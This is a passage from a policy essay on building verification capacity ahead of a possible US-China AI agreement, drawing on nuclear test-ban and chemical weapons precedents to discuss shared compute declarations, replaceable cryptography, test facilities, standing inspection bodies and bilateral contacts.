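Governments can use a common format without showing everyone every field. An article in War on the Rocks warns that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that better AI analysis lets a rival infer more from the same data. A rival could also use a registry with exact addresses as a list of targets. A government could instead give its rival regional totals and a hash of each entry, with a secret random number mixed in so that the rival could not guess the contents. Before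 an inspection, the rival would ask for the entries behind a few of the hashes, just as inspectors would ask for the network traffic behind a few of its fingerprints.

Engineers need drafts of tool-specific standards now, because two teams can't connect their prototypes without a shared draft. These standards include attestation protocols (how a chip signs a report about itself), sensor interfaces (how a meter connects to the inspectors' computers), and formats for cryptographic proofs. But a hostile test may show that the design itself is wrong, so each draft should carry a version number and an expiry date, and an agreement should refer to "the version in force" instead of copying the details into its text.

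It also helps if every tool produces results in the same format, for instance by listing the site, the hour, the declared job and whether the evidence fits that job. Inspectors could then replace a power meter with a network tap without rebuilding their database, and a government could later use the same requirements to certify monitoring equipment.

### One claim and three methods

The first claim on Amodo's list is that certain computing power "is only being used for inference and not training". Inspectors could check this with power and network meters or by re-running samples of the work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes another method, which needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would be placed inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. The table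 lists the data each method would need.

| Data | Meters | Re-running samples | Inspectors inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site | To calculate expected power use | To know how much work to sample from | To know which rooms to visit |
| What counts as training | To choose which patterns to look for | To judge the job they repeat | To judge what they read and see |
| Log of jobs, by time and group of chips | To compare with the readings | To draw the sample | To compare with work logs |
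| Faults and maintenance | To explain odd readings | To explain missing records | To explain idle machines |
| Needed by one method only | Detailed power and traffic readings, and patterns from known jobs | Model, inputs, software versions, traffic hashes | Staff lists, messages, access to buildings |

The first four rows are the same for every method, although the inspectors use the data differently, so standard-setters could draft all four now. Companies should find these rows easier to accept than the last one, which contains most of the commercial secrets.

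AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need new verification tools before they agree to a slowdown. If that is right, the shared records could be useful immediately. Few governments seem likely to let a rival's officials read their leading companies' messages, but even if they refuse, the same records will still be available for use with the meter.

### The seismologists who started twenty years early

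The best precedent for this kind of work comes from nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where scientists could not yet reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Experts had been meeting in Geneva on the problem since 1958. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, came away from one such meeting in 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would not produce concrete results. They wanted a continuous group with a political mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War.

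The Group was responsible for designing an international exchange of seismic data, and it left the treaty to diplomats. It first divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements, such as a signal's arrival time and strength, that every station would send routinely. Level II consisted mainly of the full recordings, which were far larger and would be sent only on request. AI declarations could follow the same pattern, with brief summaries of every job and detailed logs only for the jobs that inspectors pick.

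The first trial, from 15 October to 14 December 1984, tested the exchange of Level I data. Stations sent their measurements over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network, and experimental data centres compiled them into bulletins. In its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the Group called the trial very successful. The network generally delivered the data undistorted in many parts of the world, and most of the procedures worked, though some needed further development. However, because stations sent measurements without the underlying recordings, an analyst who doubted another country's measurement could not check it.

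The second trial added full recordings. In its main phase, from April to June 1991, 34 countries sent data from 60 stations to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The Group's preliminary results, given to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), show that the message format worked well, with errors in fewer than 2% of 36,000 messages. But about 20% of the 65,000 reported signals missed the deadline, and the final bulletins were generally a day or two late, with a few more than two weeks late. The weather network had trouble carrying the larger files. About half the stations were in or near Europe, which left Africa and South America poorly covered.

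The most serious problem was that the four centres often disagreed about what had happened. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had appeared in all four centres' reports. Under a real treaty, a government accused of cheating could have cited whichever centre had missed the explosion.

For the third trial, which began in January 1995, the Group used a single centre in Arlington, Virginia, with an international staff. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a review from a Norwegian seismological institute, found after the first year that one centre could handle the expected volume of data. By then 45 countries were taking part. Stations with different instruments and communication links worked well together, as long as they met minimum standards for functions, formats and calibration. The system could also accept data from other kinds of sensors, although the trial covered only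 seismic monitoring.

But recruiting countries took much longer than the Group had expected, some communication links were inadequate, and the equipment was not yet reliable enough. Almost twenty years after the Group had started, procedures for proving that data were genuine still needed more development and testing. NORSAR also concluded that organisers should plan how to evaluate such a trial before they build the system, and should have experts who don't run the trial do the evaluation.

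Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, while the Group was preparing and running this last trial. They adopted the trial's basic design, in which primary and auxiliary stations send data to one international data centre and each country can have its own national centre. Most of the primary stations they chose were already in the trial. The permanent centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000, according to North and Stead, and had received all of the prototype's software by early 2002. Many of the Group's members went on to work for the treaty organisation or to represent their countries there.

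The diplomats left it to member states, rather than the new organisation, to decide who had cheated. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna note in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that states make this judgement using the shared data and anything else they know. The Group had worked in much the same way. By 1991 it had run two trials but had not yet addressed how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, the question that mattered most to governments. Rivals in AI could likewise agree on how to log jobs long before they agree on what counts as a breach.

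It is hard to say how much time the Group saved. The negotiations took under three years, but the end of the Cold War had also made a treaty much easier to reach. The treaty has still not entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The monitoring system works anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

Testing would be harder for AI in some respects. Seismologists could practise on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and involve no trade secrets or deception. In a comparable AI trial, volunteers would have to run both honest and disguised jobs on expensive hardware. But the Group also had to wait for technology. In the 1970s its members exchanged bulletins by telex at about 80 bits a second, whereas companies could send chip declarations now. A few companies could each complete a draft declaration for one real data centre,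 and two independent teams could compile the declarations separately and compare their results. This would be the counterpart of the 1984 trial, and it might take months instead of years.

### Cryptography that inspectors can replace

The Group's unfinished work on proving that data are genuine would matter more for AI, because a company or government might gain a lot by forging a log. Most of the proposed tools rely on digital signatures to show who sent a record and on encryption to keep it secret.

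In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users may have to switch to another method. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the flaws do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both have nonetheless moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

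An engineer writing an attestation protocol this month can't tell which of the older algorithms are unsafe. A post-quantum method is clearly the better choice, but it may not stay secure either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. The attack did not affect any system in use, but it is a reason not to build an agreement around one new method.

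If a signature method fails, a cheat can forge new records and perhaps backdate them. If an encryption method fails, a rival can read every message it has intercepted and stored, and changing the method afterwards doesn't help. The best protection against the second problem is to send fewer secrets in the first place, which is another reason to keep routine declarations short. For signatures, a standard could include four requirements:

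- Every record names the algorithm that signed it, so that software can handle old and new methods side by side.
- Important records carry two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, and inspectors accept a record only if both are valid.
- A named committee can withdraw an algorithm within days, and the parties rehearse the change every year.
- Archivists sign old records again with a new method before the old one becomes unsafe.

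Using two signature methods helps a good deal. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The real figure would be higher, because the same advances in AI could threaten both.

Methods built into hardware are the most difficult to replace. Nvidia's H100 signs its attestation reports with an elliptic-curve key that the manufacturer fixes in the chip, and the post-quantum standards are meant to replace elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody can recall millions of chips to change the signing method. If that method failed, inspectors might need a separate, replaceable device to sign records in place of the chip. The device would have to accept updates, which attackers could exploit, so it should install only updates that both governments have signed.

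### What each test facility would teach

Only tests can show which of the tool-specific drafts should become standards. IFP proposes several shared facilities and contests, which a new consortium of government, companies and philanthropies would coordinate. These facilities and contests vary widely in cost and in what they would show about the four stages of readiness.

| Facility | Likely cost | What success would show |
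|---|---|---|
| Small prize | Mainly the prize money | The method solves a well-defined problem in the laboratory |
| Test rack | Over $3 million | Attackers with full access could not fool the tool on a small system |
| Test cluster | Tens of millions | The same, for jobs that run across many racks |
| Contest between cheats and inspectors | Up to about $29 million per team for hardware | The tool survives opponents who control their own machines |
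| Verifiable data centre | Probably at least as much as a test cluster | The tools work together on real jobs at a tolerable cost |

Small prizes are the quickest to start. A 2010 US law already lets federal agencies run prize competitions funded by private donors. IFP suggests one prize for identifying the type of computing job from power and other readings, and another for speeding up cryptographic proofs of AI work. Funders would pay only for a solution, but contestants would get no hardware and no money in advance. A win would be good evidence that a tool works at the laboratory stage, but an unclaimed prize might only mean that nobody could afford to enter.

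A testbed gives engineers hardware that they are allowed to tamper with and break, which they can't do in a working data centre. IFP hopes that AI and cloud companies will donate much of it. Testbeds are the most direct way to find out whether a tool can pass the hostile stage, and whether devices from different teams can use the same draft interface. A funder with $3 million could learn a lot from a single rack. But many of the disguises that worry inspectors involve spreading a job across thousands of chips, and testing those requires at least a cluster.

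The more ambitious contest would resemble the Group's trials but allow cheating. Each team, such as a company or a national AI institute, would receive a cluster of under one megawatt and run real AI jobs under a mock agreement. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement without detection or for proving that another team had broken it. A full megawatt would supply about 770 chips, or 96 servers, at the power use of an H100 data centre. If a server costs $300,000, the hardware would cost about $29 million per team, so the organisers would probably have to borrow it or use much smaller clusters. The contest could still be worth the money because it is the only item in the table that pays skilled people to look for ways a government could cheat.

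A verifiable data centre would test the third stage. A network tap and a power meter might each pass when tested separately but interfere with each other when combined, or together slow the site so much that no company would accept them. IFP expects that getting this right would take a series of pilots, and wants intelligence agencies to look for ways round the checks. The builders could begin with the site, power supply and guarded perimeter, which any tool would need, and leave space for instruments that engineers can swap.

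A figure attributed to RAND, an American research institute, puts the cost of a proof of concept for a secure data centre at $37–50 million. The figure is a rough guide to scale, but secure and verifiable data centres have partly opposite purposes, since a secure one keeps outsiders away from valuable models and a verifiable one has to let a rival's instruments in. Engineers would therefore learn from a secure pilot how to protect a checking room from thieves, but not whether the rival would believe its results.

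To learn that, the builders would need to involve the rival's engineers before construction starts. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after discovering that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure, and the building did not open until 2000. Chinese experts would have similar worries about a finished data centre in Virginia, however good its instruments were.

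## Standing bodies: what to staff now and what to leave on paper

Somebody has to keep the chip registry, run the trial declarations and decide which draft standard is in force. Ten people could probably do this next year. Inspecting data centres in several countries would take hundreds of people, and they would have no right to inspect anything until there was an agreement. Between these extremes, a government can choose among several kinds of body whose costs differ widely.

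### Four levels of commitment

The cheapest option is a written charter, which settles in advance who would belong to the body, how they would vote, who would pay and what inspectors could see. A small secretariat of five to fifteen people can keep the charter, records and contact list up to date. A technical body has engineers and laboratories that do useful work now, such as testing AI models, and could turn to verification later. A full inspectorate has enough trained inspectors and equipment to start work as soon as an agreement takes effect.

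| Level | Lead time | Yearly upkeep | What survives if the expected tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written charter | 1–2 years | Almost nothing | Nearly everything, if the charter names no device |
| Small secretariat | 4–12 months | $2–5 million | Staff, records and contacts |
| Technical body with other daily work | 1–2 years | $50–100 million, mostly for the daily work | Most of the staff and laboratories |
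| Full inspectorate | 3–5 years | $100–150 million | Managers, offices and procedures, but few of the instruments |

These are rough estimates, based mostly on the bodies described below. A full inspectorate would need about 200 full-time inspectors, assuming that teams of four visited each of the 500 or so data centres above 10 megawatts twice a year and that each visit took two weeks including travel and reports (8,000 person-weeks in total). An inspectorate that covered only the largest sites in two countries could be much smaller and might be ready in two years.

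The charter can take longer to write than the secretariat takes to staff, because governments have to agree on the charter's text, while one government with a budget can hire ten people. Diplomats should therefore start on the charter early, even though it costs almost nothing to maintain.

### The test ban commission

The longest trial of building an institution in advance began with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty has still not taken effect because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to have the verification system ready by the time the treaty took effect, and the Commission's secretariat started work in Vienna four months later. Most people call the Commission the CTBTO, after the permanent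 organisation it is preparing.

The CTBTO runs a worldwide network of stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had certified 293 of a planned 321 stations by the end of 2025 and employed 325 staff. Its budget was $139.3 million a year for 2025 and 2026. It spent about $158 million in 2025 because it also drew on funds for equipment and multi-year projects.

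The CTBTO's monitoring network was useful long before it was complete. According to the organization's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, it detected North Korea's first test in October 2006 with only 60% of the system operating. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected traces of a radioactive gas that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. The network located later tests more precisely. The Arms Control Association reports that analysts could place the 2006 explosion within an area of 880 square kilometres, and the 2013 one within 181. The precision improved partly because the network had more stations and partly because North Korea's bombs were getting bigger.

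Progress then slowed. In 2014 the head of the CTBTO described the network as 90% complete (IPS, *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014). Eleven years later the CTBTO had certified 91% of the stations, and work had not started on 13 of the rest. Finishing the last tenth of an international network probably depends more on host governments than on engineers, so anyone planning one for AI should make sure it is useful when only 60% complete.

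Construction was also the smaller part of the bill. CTBTO (2025) gives a running total of about $3.1 billion, of which $558 million went on installing and upgrading stations. The remaining four-fifths paid for everything else, including operations and staff. In 2025 the CTBTO had 62 projects under way or finished to replace or renovate ageing equipment, and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or close to it. The treaty leaves the running costs of 120 auxiliary seismic stations to the countries that host them. Some developing countries have struggled to pay, and the European Union and others have helped.

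The network's limits became clear in February 2026, when the US government accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The US estimated its magnitude at 2.75 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). In response, CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and these events were far smaller. China denied the accusation, and an outside expert told NPR (2026) that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

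The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such disputes, but nobody can request one until it takes effect. An AI body could have a similar problem, with meters in many data centres but no right to investigate an odd reading. Its founders could reduce this risk by adding a voluntary inspection procedure that any two members can use immediately. A country with something to hide would refuse, but the procedure would give an innocent country a quick way to clear itself.

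Building early may also have weakened the case for ratification. Spring and Dodge (2013), in *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, recall that the treaty's supporters had told the US Senate the network would not be built unless the Senate ratified. The US and other countries built most of it anyway. Spring and Dodge wrote for the Heritage Foundation, which opposes the treaty, but their argument has merit because the US now gets the data without a binding ban on its own tests. Senators had other reasons to refuse, so it is hard to say how much this mattered. Advocates who want to use a pre-built AI body to attract signatures could reserve some benefit, such as access to detailed records, for countries that sign.

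The CTBTO therefore shows that rival states will pay for decades to prepare for a treaty that is not in force, and that what they build can work, but not that preparing brings the treaty closer. Its technical task was also easier than an AI body's would be. Explosions shake the ground as they did in 1996, so an old seismometer is still useful, while a device designed for today's chips may be useless in five years. The CTBTO's software was easier to replace than its sensors, and in 2025 its technical working group approved a machine-learning method as the new starting point for its analysts. An AI body would need to replace its sensors as easily as the CTBTO replaces software.

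### Why daily work helps

The CTBTO's monitoring network and data centre, which have 181 staff between them, work every day, while another part of the organisation mostly waits. Natural earthquakes give the analysts constant practice, and the engineers find out quickly when a station fails. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had also signed agreements to receive the data for tsunami warnings, and researchers in 13 countries had contracts to access them. Many of these users would object if the network closed, whatever they thought of nuclear treaties.

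The nuclear test-ban treaty organization's on-site inspection division has 33 staff but no real inspections to carry out. This is partly deliberate, since inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect. The division has held three full-scale exercises, in 2008, 2014 and 2026. The last gap was longer than planned, partly because Sri Lanka withdrew as host in February 2025. An idle AI inspectorate would have the same trouble keeping its skills. Good engineers will not wait six years for a treaty when an AI company will hire them now. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only a third of the original team will remain after five years, and their replacements will have learned the job from manuals.

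Budgets also depend on visible results. A minister can cut a body that only waits without hearing complaints the next month, but a minister who wants to cut a body that issues tsunami warnings has to explain who will issue them instead.

This protection is incomplete. By the end of 2025, CTBTO members had paid about 84% of the dollar part of that year's dues, down from 95% a year earlier, and inflation is reducing the value of the organization's frozen budget. The Hudson Institute reports that some members of Congress would fund the monitoring system but not the overheads in Vienna. About a third of the CTBTO's staff do not work directly on verification, but some of them negotiate with host countries and buy equipment, and the monitoring stations would soon stop working if nobody did this.

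Daily work can also crowd out preparation. An institute that has to test a new model every week will keep postponing the inspection manual. The simplest protection is a separate budget for verification and a few staff whom the director cannot reassign without explaining why.

### The chemical weapons commission

Preparation for the chemical weapons inspectorate ended much sooner. The convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 (SIPRI, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). From that year until 1997, a commission worked to set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would do the inspecting (OPCW, *Preparatory Commission*). By December 1993 the commission had identified the tasks that would strain its resources most, including buying and testing equipment, setting up a laboratory, and recruiting and training inspectors.

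The convention took effect on 29 April 1997. By then the commission had approved 373 posts, 140 of them for inspectors from the first training group, according to the OPCW's first budget. Inspections began in June. The OPCW's 1998 budget provided for 491 posts and 141 million guilders, about $70 million at the time. That is roughly $140 million in today's money, close to what the CTBTO costs now.

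Because of four years of preparation, the inspectors could start within weeks, which is the purpose of building an institution early. But they could not enter American commercial plants until the US passed legislation.

The rules for entry into force probably explain more of the difference between the two treaties than anything their commissions did. The chemical weapons convention needed ratification by any 65 countries, while the test ban needs it from 44 particular countries, which gives each of them a veto. An AI agreement would be worth little without both the US and China, but it need not give a veto to forty others. Both treaties take effect 180 days after the last necessary ratification, so the chemical commission knew six months in advance when it would need working inspectors. An AI agreement could include a shorter delay, during which the body would call up its reserves and install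 equipment.

### The candidates in 2026

No existing AI body is an inspectorate, but some could become useful parts of a verification system fairly quickly. The table gives rough estimates of how soon.

| Body | Time until useful for verification | Yearly cost | If the expected tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About 1 year after new funding | At least $84 million proposed | Continues testing models |
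| UK AI Security Institute | Under 1 year | About £66 million in 2025 | Continues testing models |
| International network of institutes | 6–12 months | Little beyond its members' own budgets | Continues joint tests |
| UN scientific panel | Its next yearly report | Small | Continues its assessments |
| AI Verification Consortium (proposed) | 6–12 months for a core team | Mostly grants and hardware | Funds a different tool |

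CAISI is the obvious place for the American government to keep technical staff. IFP proposes $84 million for 184 people, or about $460,000 each, including equipment. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended $50–100 million, so the idea has some support on the right. But IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants the center to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and to place staff inside the leading companies. Staff who have watched a company allocate its chips would be much better at designing a declaration that operators can't easily evade.

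At that cost per head, a verification team of 15 would need about $7 million a year. CAISI should recruit mostly network and hardware engineers, because the verification field has few people to spare. The team could analyse the shared data for the US government, as national data centres do for their governments under the test ban, but it could not become the joint inspectorate, because Beijing won't accept readings from an office of the US Commerce Department.

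Britain's institute is the best evidence of how fast a government can build a technical body. The government announced a taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and published the first results of its model tests in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. Strong backing from the prime minister and a willingness to pay well helped. The institute's 2025 budget was close to what IFP wants for CAISI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. It kept its staff and laboratories, so a technical body can evidently survive a change of mandate. For verification, its main drawback is again that China would see it as belonging to the other side.

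The international network of national AI institutes is mostly a way for existing bodies to work together. Governments launched it in November 2024, and its members have since run several joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same models. These tests are good training for inspectors who will have to agree on how to interpret measurements. China is not a member, and IFP wants the network to cooperate with China's counterpart institute on risk guidelines and verification methods.

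IFP's other reason for involving more countries is that American and Chinese companies use a lot of computing power abroad. The White House says Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, using Nvidia chips in Thailand that it accessed through cloud services. Inspectors who visited only American and Chinese sites would have missed those chips. The network could start by asking each member to declare one data centre in the common format. This would take few resources and show which countries can produce the figures at all.

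The UN scientific panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly assessment of AI. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024, adopted its terms of reference in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, over American objections. Setting up a body with no laboratory and no powers thus took 17 months, which suggests that a UN inspectorate would take a very long time. The panel cannot check anything itself, but it could publish an annual list of which verification tools have passed which tests. A list from scientists of many countries, including China, might carry more weight in Beijing than one from CAISI, though it would carry less in Washington.

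The AI Verification Consortium is still a proposal, but it is the only one of the five whose main purpose would be verification. IFP wants it to decide with governments and companies what they need to verify and by when, track whether each tool is on schedule, and give grants to technical teams. It would also advise American diplomats on which measures an agreement could use. CAISI and industry would lead it together.

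The consortium is probably the best candidate for new money now. Its core team of ten would have daily work from the start, and most of its budget would go to engineers who are already building tools, who would not have to leave that work for an idle inspectorate. It could also shorten the wait for the tools, which none of the other four is set up to do. If one tool failed, the consortium could move its grants to another, provided its managers had not staked their reputations on the first.

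The consortium's weakness is that it is American. IFP argues that official American participation from the beginning would build confidence in the technology. That is true in Washington, but it could reduce confidence in Beijing. The consortium could publish its designs and pay a few foreign teams to attack them. A separate joint body will have to do the rest of the work of winning Beijing's trust, and it can exist only as a charter until both governments want it.

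### Reserve lists and exercises

A government can have the ability to inspect without employing inspectors all year. The CTBTO keeps 140 people from national institutions on a roster of surrogate inspectors, with another 96 in training. From October to December 2025, everyone on the roster had the status "pending refresher" until they passed two timed tests. Such tests cost little and give current evidence of each person's skills.

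A roster of a hundred AI experts might cost about $3 million a year. Training each expert for ten days at $1,500 a day would cost $1.5 million, and clearances and a few administrators might cost another $1.5 million. A hundred permanent inspectors would cost over $40 million a year at the CTBTO's average budget per staff member.

The return of UN inspectors to Iraq in 2002 shows how quickly a trained roster can start work. The UN created a new inspection commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, while Iraq was refusing to admit inspectors. UNMOVIC spent almost three years training people, most of whom kept their ordinary jobs. The Security Council ordered new inspections on 8 November 2002, and the first teams were at work on 27 November. The teams also needed the permanent headquarters staff that supported them.

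AI experts would be harder to borrow. Most people who understand large data centres work for companies that could be inspected, and no company will want a competitor's engineer in its server room. Employers will also want to keep their best people during a crisis, so the contracts should oblige them to release staff within a fixed number of days. The roster also needs enough academics, retired engineers and people from neutral countries to staff the most sensitive inspections.

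Exercises show whether any of this works. About 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment went to Namibia for the CTBTO's latest one, scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The inspectors had to search about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) puts the cost at N$150 million, roughly US$9 million. That is about 6% of the CTBTO's yearly budget, for an event it holds about once a decade. The 2014 exercise in Jordan took four years to prepare.

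AI inspectors could practise far more often. The cheapest exercise would take a day and need only a room. Officials would receive an odd meter reading and decide whom to call, what to request and what to tell the press. Once a year, a team from the roster could inspect part of a volunteer's data centre. If 1,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each stood idle for five days, the operator would lose $240,000, which a government could refund. Some of the volunteers should try to hide a forbidden job, and outside evaluators should judge the result. The CTBTO also uses outside evaluators, and it tracks each lesson until somebody has acted on it.

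Such an exercise also tests the institution before its tool exists. The team can use a fake meter with invented readings and still discover that visas take six weeks or that nobody has authority to open a locked cage. These problems would delay a real inspection as much as a faulty sensor would.

### Keeping a body from entrenching the wrong mandate

The main objection to founding a body early is that it may defend the job it was first given. Inspectors who have spent five years learning to read power meters will tend to find reasons why meters are the best method. Winter and Bullock's warning that regulatory regimes are hard to change also applies to the bodies that run them.

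The first defence is a charter that limits what a body may do without fixing the tools it must use. For example, a charter could limit the body to checking declarations from large computing sites, by any method its members approve. If it limited the body to reading power meters, the body would fail if the meters did. The charter should also list things the body may not do, such as licensing models or deciding who has broken an agreement, unless its members vote to extend its mandate. This protects against the body growing too powerful but does little to prevent it from being useless.

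Review dates are a better way to deal with bodies that are no longer useful, if the reviewers have real authority. Texas has regularly reviewed its state agencies since the late 1970s, and the legislature has abolished or merged more than 90 of them. Each agency closes on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to keep it, and a separate commission examines it beforehand. Most agencies survive, but often with changes to their duties. An AI body would need its first review after about two years, since the 12 years that Texas typically allows would cover several generations of chips. The reviewers should have no stake in the tool the body favours, and they should ask how its members would design the body if they were founding it today.

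Closing clauses on their own have a weaker record. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, extended them briefly, and made 14 permanent in March 2006. Legislators rarely want to be responsible for ending something that might have prevented a disaster, and they would be just as reluctant to close an AI inspectorate. But a body without a closing date can linger. UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, but the Security Council did not close the commission until June 2007.

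A closing date can also do harm. Staff start looking for other jobs a year or more before it, and in an international body a single member might block renewal to win an unrelated concession. It would be safer to decide on renewal at least a year ahead, by a majority that includes both main rivals. If they fail to agree, the body should keep only its charter, records, roster and two or three staff. This would cost perhaps $1 million a year, and the members could rebuild the body in months if a tool arrived later.

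## Trust relationships: what to start between rivals now

An official in Washington who sees an odd meter reading from a Chinese data centre needs a contact in Beijing whom they can ask about it. A charter can create both officials' jobs, but the two will only understand each other quickly if they have worked together before. Building that working relationship takes a long time but very little money.

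Most of the money goes on travel and duty officers. Sending 15 experts to four meetings a year at $5,000 a trip costs a government $300,000. A desk staffed around the clock needs about five people, who cost $1 million a year at $200,000 each. The total, $1.3 million, is about 1% of the nuclear test-ban organisation's budget.

The time is harder to reduce. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, and the first session took place four months later, in September. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that the process will take at least one to two years, partly because the countries need counterpart institutions that understand each other.

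The word "trust" is slightly misleading here. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if the two countries agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. But officials would still have to negotiate those signs and recognise them when they appear. To do that, they need to know how the other government works and who makes its decisions, even if they doubt much of what it tells them.

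### What the relationship consists of

Known counterparts are the people on each side who would handle a problem and have already met. They should include engineers as well as diplomats, since a diplomat may not be able to judge whether a broken cooling system explains a reading.

Agreeing on a shared vocabulary takes more work than it seems to. After the Beijing summit in May, the Chinese and U.S. governments both announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the term. Such ambiguity can help two leaders end a summit happily, but it is dangerous in an alert about a runaway AI system.

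A tested channel is a phone line or message system that both sides use regularly, so they know that it works and who will answer. Joint technical work means experiments that engineers from both countries design and run together. It is the slowest of the four to arrange and probably the most useful for verification, because engineers are more likely to believe a measurement they helped make.

### How relationships decay

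Suppose a quarter of the officials on each side change jobs every year. The chance that both members of a given pair of counterparts are still in post is then 56% after one year and 32% after two. With three such pairs, the chance that at least one is still in place after two years is 68%. These figures assume that people leave independently, but an election can remove a whole American team at once.

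Something like that has already happened. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, left the White House when the administration changed and later joined Anthropic. The next official talks came 28 months after the first. A written result lasted better than the contacts. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treated that agreement as something the new administration could build on.

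Political disputes can also interrupt contact even when the people involved are still in their jobs. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks with the US, including regular meetings on safety at sea that began in 1998. The safety meetings did not resume until April 2024.

The AI dialogue may be vulnerable in the same way. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September session took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. That gave it an experienced team and a place on the calendar, but it also means a tariff dispute could stop the AI talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on relations. Governments can reduce the risk by having scientists, technical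 agencies and armed forces keep separate contacts, and by requiring departing officials to introduce their successors in person.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two commitments on AI, to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) report both. The White House uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese statements use "AI".

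On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert.

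Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in or by November. By 17 November they had not announced a date for it separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and neither appears to have reported a separate session since. The leaders' meeting may have replaced that round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced little on AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI safety risks, and the two sides agree to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report does not mention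 this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work.

| Subject | What the governments have agreed | What is known to operate, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Exchanges on risks and benefits | One session in September, as part of trade talks |
| Incident channel | To establish one | No announced opening, staff or threshold |
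| Military crisis communication | To sign a memorandum | Few public details |
| Testing of advanced models | Nothing public, though the US expects an exchange | Nothing announced |
| Humans in military AI decisions | A principle, according to Bessent | No published procedure |

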